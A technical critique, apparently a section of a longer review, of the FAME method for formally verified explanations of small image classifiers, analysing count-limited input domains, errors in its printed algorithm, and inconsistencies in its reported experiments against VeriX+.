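Ω^m(x; A) = all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in each feature and in at most m features outside A.

This domain has the same form as a node in FocusBranch. If m + |A| changes are allowed in total, the domain is the node with S = A at level |A|. The largest value of a linear function g over the domain is g(x), plus the contributions of all features in A, plus the m largest contributions of the remaining features.

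Boumazouza and colleagues describe the refined domain as smaller, and it is smaller than Ω^(m+|A|)(x), where the m + |A| changes may fall anywhere. The reduction comes from knowing which features most of the changes belong to. For the same m, the refined domain is larger than Ω^m(x), because it also lets all of A vary.

A slightly larger example shows this gain. Let five features start at 0 with ε = 1, let

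z = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 4,

and let the rival's lead be ReLU(z) − 7.1. Features 3, 4 and 5 can all vary together, since they raise z to at most 7. The first round does not manage to free all three:

- With m = 2, z stays between 0 and 8 and the bound is exact, but the batch can have only two features.
- With m = 3, the program must allow for changes to features 1 and 2 as well as one of the others, so z ranges from −1 to 9. The baseline rises to −2.6 and three features cost 2.7, which is just too much.
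- With m = 4 or 5, the bounds are looser still, and again only two features fit.

Suppose the program has freed features 3 and 4. In the next round with m = 1, those two contribute at most 2 to the change in z, and the largest remaining feature contributes another 2. The range is again 0 to 8, where the bound is exact. The baseline is −3.1 and the three features add 3, so Φ is −0.1 and the program can free feature 5 too. This domain allows three changes, as Ω³(x) does, but at most one of them can be to a feature with a weight of 2.

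In each round, FAME tries every m from 1 to the number of features not yet freed and keeps the largest new batch. The soundness argument still holds because, if a new batch B has at most m features, every input in which only the features in A and B vary lies in Ω^m(x; A). The rounds stop when no m in this range frees a new feature. Each successful round frees at least one feature, so there can be no more successful rounds than features.

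### Single tests at the end

FAME then tests the remaining features one at a time. It lets the feature vary along with those already freed, fixes the others, and computes linear bounds over the resulting box. If the bounds prove that the prediction holds, the feature joins the free set. This step doesn't need the count limit, because each test specifies exactly which features vary.

This step still goes through the features in a particular order, although the paper presents FAME as removing the need for one. A bad order does less harm here because most of the features that are easy to free may already have been freed.

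According to the paper, testing features one at a time can take up to n(n + 1)/2 bound computations for n features, because the printed algorithm returns to the start of the list after every success. For 784 pixels, that would be 307,720 computations. A single pass of at most 784 tests would usually give the same result, because a feature that failed with a smaller free set will normally fail again with a larger one, since the domain has only grown. Exceptions can occur because linear bounds do not always loosen as the domain grows.

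Testing features one at a time can free any batch that FAME certifies, as long as the batch's features are tested one after another. Each test uses a smaller domain than the batch did, and its bound is normally at least as tight. However, single tests may take the features in a poor order. In the five-feature example, testing in numerical order frees feature 1, rejects 2, frees 3 and then rejects 4 and 5. This frees two features instead of three, and no other single feature can be added to those two. FAME avoids starting with feature 1 because it chooses features by cost. VeriX+ would avoid this too, because it also starts with the features that the bounds show to be least influential.

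Boumazouza and colleagues give a different reason why batches can do better, but their example is impossible. In it, freeing feature 1 alone gives b + c₁ > 0 and freeing feature 2 alone gives b + c₂ > 0, but freeing both gives b + c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0. This requires both c₁ and c₂ to be negative, which the definition of a cost rules out. With a given set of linear functions, every part of a certified batch also has a certificate.

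The same observation simplifies one of the paper's propositions, which states that no larger set containing the final free set has a certificate, provided that the program solves every knapsack problem exactly. When bounds tighten on smaller domains, the single tests ensure this even with the greedy rule. But a free set that cannot grow is not necessarily the largest. In the five-feature example, {1, 3} cannot grow, although {3, 4, 5} is a larger free set.

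Because linear bounds are incomplete, the explanation may still contain features that could safely vary. To remove them, FAME can pass its result to VeriX+, which uses an exact solver. The number of features VeriX+ frees shows how far FAME's result was from a minimal explanation.

### Errors in the printed algorithm

The batch procedure needs two corrections before it matches the proof. The more serious error is that it omits the costs of features that are already free. In each new round, the printed program calls the greedy procedure with the refined domain and the remaining candidates. The greedy procedure starts from an empty set and adds up costs only for new features. But the free features, A, can still vary, so Φ has to include their costs from the start. The program could instead add these costs to the baseline, but the listing does not show this.

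In the four-feature example, this omission gives a false result. After features 1 and 2 are freed, the refined domain with m = 1 has a baseline of −1.85, and each feature adds up to about 0.92. The printed procedure computes −1.85 + 0.92 = −0.93 for feature 3 and frees it. The correct sum includes all three features and equals 0.9. The network reaches this value when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, so the rival class wins.

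The size check is also off by one. The program tests whether |A| ≤ m before it adds a feature, which lets a batch of m features grow to m + 1. The test should be |A| < m. In the first round of the four-feature example the mistake does no harm, but it does in the two-feature example from the discussion of VeriX, where the rival's lead is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5.

With ε = 1 and m = 1, the sum inside the ReLU never exceeds 0, so the bound is exactly −0.5 and both features contribute nothing to it. The printed test admits both, an error that a batch certificate should prevent, because the lead reaches 0.5 when both are 1.

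Together, the two errors can free every feature. In the second round of the four-feature example, the printed program may add two features at m = 1. It computes −1.85 + 1.83 = −0.02 and frees features 3 and 4. The explanation is then empty, which would mean that the prediction holds throughout the ε-box, but the rival's lead reaches 1.9 there.

A separate step, outside the batch procedure, uses adversarial attacks to find features that must stay in the explanation. If an attack changes the prediction by varying only feature i and the features already free, feature i must stay fixed. The counterexample remains valid as more features are freed, so the program can attack all the candidates in parallel and add every feature it finds to the explanation at once. Features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together, so freeing several at once requires the certificate Φ.

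The listing for this step gives the attack the set of all features except i. In the listing for single tests, the set in the same position contains the features that vary. If it means the same here, the attack varies everything but feature i, and its success is no evidence about i. In the four-feature example, any three features can change the prediction, so the program would mark all four as necessary even though two can be freed. If the set instead contains the features that stay fixed, the attack varies feature i alone, which is sound but finds fewer necessary features. Once features 1 and 2 are free, for example, it misses feature 3, which can change the prediction when varied together with them but not alone.

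These errors do not undermine the method, because every batch that FAME frees satisfies the soundness argument once the costs of A are included and the size check is strict. The public descriptions of DECOMON do not show whether the program behind the experiments contains the errors. The DECOMON README lists boxes, three kinds of norm ball and convex sets described by their corners, but no count limit. Both Boumazouza and Ducoffe also name a library called XAIrobas, which appears to handle the explanations and may contain the code for the count limit.

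The option for convex sets described by their corners would be impractical here, because the convex hull of Ω^m(x) has a corner for every choice of m features and every combination of directions, about 78 trillion for 784 pixels and m = 5. However, the library's design would make a direct solution easy. According to Airbus's documentation, each type of domain comes with a method for minimizing a linear function over it, and the top-m rule provides this method for a count-limited domain.

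A wrongly freed set could also go unnoticed in the later steps. If varying the features in A can already change the prediction, every test that adds another feature also fails. The single tests and VeriX+ would then free nothing more, and the result would look minimal. One more verifier call at the end, with exactly the freed features allowed to vary, would catch the error. In the four-feature example, this check passes for {1, 2}, with a bound of −0.1, and fails for any larger set.

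## What the FAME experiments show about the limit

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small image classifiers and then ran FAME alone on a larger one. FAME was usually faster and gave smaller explanations on three of the four small networks. The count limit is one of several possible reasons for these results, and the experiments do little to separate its effect from theirs.

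### FAME against VeriX+

The four networks are very small by current standards. Two classify MNIST digits (ε = 0.05) and two classify traffic signs (ε = 0.01). The VeriX+ group had trained all four. Each fully connected network has 20 ReLU neurons, in two layers of ten. The architecture tables also list 20 ReLU neurons for each convolutional network, in one layer, but give no activation for the convolutional layers.

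The team took 100 images from each dataset. They averaged only over images whose prediction is not robust when all features vary, and did not report how many such images there were. On MNIST a feature is one pixel. The paper does not specify the unit for traffic signs, but its explanation sizes for VeriX+ are close to those that Wu and colleagues published in pixels.

| Network | VeriX+ alone, size | Time | FAME without exact step, size | Time | FAME with exact step, size | Time |
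|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 s | 225.1 | 8.8 s | 224.4 | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 s | 122.1 | 5.6 s | 113.5 | 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 s | 332.7 | 5.3 s | 332.7 | 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 s | 322.4 | 7.4 s | 322.4 | 138.1 s |

After the exact step, in which VeriX+ tries to shrink FAME's result, explanations were 20% and 29% smaller on MNIST than those from VeriX+ alone. They were 5% smaller on the convolutional traffic-sign network but 6% larger on the fully connected one, although the paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller. A larger explanation doesn't indicate an error, because the two programs free features in different orders.

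FAME's gains on MNIST depend on the baseline. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, with the same ε and feature order, VeriX+ averaged 180 and 101 pixels, fewer than FAME's 224 and 114. The two groups may have used different networks, images or time limits.

FAME's best-known result is a 25-fold speed-up over VeriX+ on the convolutional traffic-sign network, from 185 seconds per image to 7.4. But the 185 seconds include VeriX+'s work to make its set minimal, while the 7.4 seconds produce a set not yet proved minimal. When FAME also ran the exact step, it took 138 seconds and the speed-up fell to 1.3. That step added 131 seconds and freed no further inputs, so FAME's sets were apparently minimal already. On the other networks, the complete procedure was 6.1 times as fast as VeriX+ (traffic signs, fully connected), 1.7 times as fast (MNIST, convolutional) and no faster (MNIST, fully connected).

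### The distance to a minimal explanation

Boumazouza and colleagues define the distance to minimality as the number of features in FAME's explanation that the exact step can still free. The final explanation is a subset of FAME's, so the average distance should equal the difference between the average sizes of the two explanations, but the reported distances are far larger.

| Network | Features freed by the exact step, from the average sizes | Reported figure |
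|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.7 | 44.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8.6 | 104.1 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.0 | 219.6 |

The text calls the first two reported figures distances to minimality, but the results table labels their column "candidate-set". The column probably counts the features that adversarial attacks had failed to prove necessary and that VeriX+ then had to test, which would make it an upper limit on the distance. The run times fit this reading, since the exact step added 131 seconds when 220 candidates remained and 4 seconds when 12 remained.

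On this reading, FAME's linear bounds found almost everything that an exact solver could free. That is plausible for networks with 20 ReLU neurons. But VeriX+ would also find nothing to free if the cost error in the printed algorithm had made FAME's free sets invalid. The paper does not report a separate check of the complete freed sets for these four networks, so the small differences alone do not show that the sets were valid.

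### Repeated rounds that made explanations larger

The same experiments compared one round of batch freeing with repeated rounds. They also compared the greedy rule with a mixed-integer solver that finds the largest batch allowed by the bounds. The table gives average explanation sizes before the exact step.

| Network | One round, greedy | One round, solver | Repeated rounds, greedy | Repeated rounds, solver |
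|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 448.4 | 441.1 | 225.1 | 229.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 190.3 | 181.2 | 122.1 | 124.9 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 243.2 | 236.9 | 332.7 | 331.8 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 379.3 | 372.7 | 322.4 | 322.4 |

In a single round, the greedy rule left at most about nine more features in the explanation than the solver did, and it was 9 to 13 times as fast. Over repeated rounds it was 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, and on MNIST its explanations were slightly smaller than the solver's. This can happen because the largest batch in one round does not always leave the best options for the next.

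The third row is odd because repeated rounds raised the average size from 243 to 333 on the fully connected traffic-sign network. The algorithm as described cannot increase the size for any single image, because its first round already tries every m, including the full box, and later rounds only add to the free set.

Mislabelled columns do not explain the increase. If the single-round figures were numbers of freed features, the solver would have freed fewer than the greedy rule on all four networks, although it is supposed to find the largest batch. More likely, the averages cover different images or the program differed from the published description. For example, robust images have empty explanations, so including them in only one of the averages would lower that average.

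This matters for the count limit because Boumazouza and colleagues use the same two columns to measure the effect of refining the domain, citing the 36% reduction on the convolutional MNIST network, from 190 features to 122. Even if both averages cover the same images, the refined domain may not account for the whole reduction, because the printed procedure for repeated rounds ends with the single tests.

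### A larger network and an unexplained drop

The largest test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition with five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and shortcuts that skip some layers. Its developers had trained it to resist changes of up to 2/255, the ε used in this test. Each image had 1,024 features, one per pixel, with the three colour channels grouped together. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network, while FAME, running on an A100 GPU, finished on every image it processed.

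| Version of FAME | Average pixels freed | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 5.5 | 0.5% |
| Repeated rounds | 476.4 | 46.5% |
| Repeated rounds, then single tests and final checks | 240.8 | 23.5% |

Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image, compared with 51 seconds for one round. Boumazouza and colleagues regard the rise from 5.5 to 476 pixels as proof that tightening the domain is critical. They do not comment on the drop to 241 in the full procedure. Single tests can only add to the free set, so the full procedure should free at least 476 pixels.

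The averages may cover different images. The paper describes the 241, but not the 476, as an average "across the full dataset". The lower figure is almost exactly half the higher one, which would happen if FAME had freed nothing on half of the images and the higher average excluded them. However, the paper gives a sample of 100 images for all three versions. In the single-round results, the solver also freed fewer pixels on average than the greedy rule (5.37 against 5.53), which an optimal solver cannot do on the same images with the same bounds.

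Another possibility is that the "final safety checks", which the paper mentions as part of the full procedure but does not describe, recompute the bounds with all the freed pixels varying and reject sets that fail. In that case, some of the 476 pixels never had a valid certificate. The printed algorithm would produce sets that fail because it omits earlier costs.

The labels could also be wrong. The paper calls the 476 a "size" when it compares the greedy rule with the solver. If 476 and 241 were both explanation sizes, the single tests would have removed about 235 more pixels, which is a change in the expected direction. But the paper also describes the 476 as 46% of the image freed, so the same mistake would have to appear more than once.

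None of these explanations is certain. The figure of 241 is safer to quote because it describes the full procedure's output. It corresponds to an average explanation of 783 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute that size mainly to loose linear bounds in deep networks and expect α-CROWN to help.

### The limit switched on and off

The only direct evidence on the count limit is a pair of scatter plots that compare FAME with VeriX+ on explanation size and run time. Circles mark results with the limit, and squares those without it. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, the squares tend to lie closer to the line where FAME and VeriX+ give explanations of equal size, or even above it, so FAME's explanations tend to be smaller with the limit. The paper doesn't report averages for either group or how many images the limit helped on.

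It is also unclear whether each image appears in both groups. The FAME paper describes the limited domain as highly effective "when successful", and says that FAME falls back on a binary search when it finds no valid batch. If the squares are the images on which this happened, the plot compares easy images with hard ones, and the difference between the groups shows little about what the limit does for a given image.

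Even a paired comparison would mix the effect of the limit with the effect of repeated rounds. Without the limit, the domain is the full ε-box in every round, so the second round produces the same linear functions as the first. The limit makes the domain change after each batch, so recomputing can give different bounds.

Earlier results suggest that batches are useful without a limit. In the June 2025 talk, Boumazouza compared three ways of computing an explanation: an exact solver alone, a pipeline that tries attacks and linear bounds first, and the same pipeline with batches. The slides do not mention a limit.

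| Task | Measure | Exact solver alone | Pipeline | Pipeline with batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 inputs | Time per explanation | 3,877 s | 1,783 s | 496 s |
| MNIST, 784 inputs | Explanation size | 111.9 | 111.9 | 110.9 |
| Aircraft fatigue, 216 inputs | Time per explanation | about 19 min | about 11 min | 2.1 s |
| Aircraft fatigue, 216 inputs | Explanation size | 107 | 72 | 36 |

The second task used an industrial network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it. One bound computation freed an average of 176 of the network's 216 inputs, leaving 40, close to the final 36. On MNIST, batches cut the time by a factor of 3.6 but hardly changed the explanations, so a large saving in time is not evidence for the limit. The results cannot show how much the limit added in the later paper, because its four networks differ from these.

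### Whether the limit reached the inner bounds

The limit on how many inputs may change can tighten a proof only if the program uses it when computing the neurons' intervals. Boumazouza and colleagues write that they ran CROWN in the DECOMON library "with an $l_{\infty}$-norm", which describes the ε-box. They may have been naming only the limit on the size of each change and handled the count limit in their own code. But the phrase also fits a program that computed every bound over the full box and used m only to cap the batch.

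DECOMON's public descriptions do not settle the question. *Decomon*, which introduces the library, and the README in Ducoffe's development copy list no count limit. Ducoffe's April 2025 presentation, which covers a newer branch of the code, adds polytopes for small inputs, discrete sets of points and random noise, but no count limit.

Setting the norm to l0 in the existing norm-ball class would not give a user a count limit either, because Airbus documents that class's norm calculation only for powers 1 and 2. In the same documentation, Airbus lists a grid domain and some functions for subset sums, which involve choosing terms to add up, but does not explain what they do. The code for the count limit may be in XAIrobas or unpublished.

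The paper reports a rise from 5.5 to 476 pixels on ResNet-2B before the single tests. This could not have happened if the program had used m only as a cap and added up all costs correctly, because the highest m would then have produced the largest batch and later rounds would have freed nothing. Either the limit did tighten the bounds between rounds, or the program left out the costs of features it had already freed and reused the same allowance in every round. The second explanation would also fit the later drop to 241, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

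The run times also make it doubtful that the program tried every m, as the printed algorithm does. On ResNet-2B, the first round would take 1,024 bound computations. The program stops only after a round fails, and that last round would take one computation for each pixel still fixed, or about 548 on average. If each computation took 51 seconds, the reported time for a single round, these two rounds alone would take 22 hours, but the reported run time is 32 minutes. The program may have tried only some values of m or processed many in parallel, and part of the 51 seconds may be network setup time that is not repeated for each computation.

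The limit is also likely to have only a modest effect in the first round. On the fully connected MNIST network, a single round freed 336 of 784 pixels on average. Freeing that many at once requires m to be at least 336, so each neuron's interval has to allow for changes to the 336 pixels that influence it most. If all pixels had equal influence, this would narrow the first-layer intervals by 57%, but the reduction is smaller when some pixels matter much more than others. Later rounds could gain more, because once 336 pixels with little influence are free, a round with m = 10 has to allow for changes to only those and ten others.

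### An experiment that would separate the effects

To check whether the limit affected the inner bounds, the program could print the neurons' intervals and the baseline for m = 1 and for the full box, using one image on which some neurons have an uncertain sign. If the values were the same in both cases, m would be acting only as a cap.

Measuring the benefit would require running several versions of FAME on the same images, with the same greedy rule and no single tests at the end.

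| Version | Domain used for the bounds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | every feature may vary by up to ε | one |
| Count limit | at most m features may vary, for every m | one |
| Refined count limit | freed features and at most m others may vary, for every m | repeated |
| Chosen box | freed features and the k cheapest others may vary | repeated |

The first two versions differ only in the limit, so comparing them would isolate the limit's effect on a single batch. Comparing the second with the third would show the effect of further rounds. The experiment should also report explanation sizes after equal numbers of bound computations, so that gains from extra computation are not mistaken for a better method.

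The chosen box is the strongest alternative to the count-limited domain. To build it, the program ranks the remaining features by their costs in the previous round, lets the k lowest-cost features vary and fixes the rest. For m = k, this box lies inside the refined count-limited domain, so its bounds should usually be tighter. However, the program must pick the k features before it computes the bounds, whereas the count-limited domain covers every possible choice at once. If the chosen box freed as many features as the count-limited domain, FAME would not need the count limit. VeriX+ already tests blocks of features in an order based on bounds, which is similar, but it uses an exact solver and does not update the order.

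Every version should end with a bound computation in which exactly the freed features vary. Sets that fail this check should not count as explanations, even if the exact step frees no more features.
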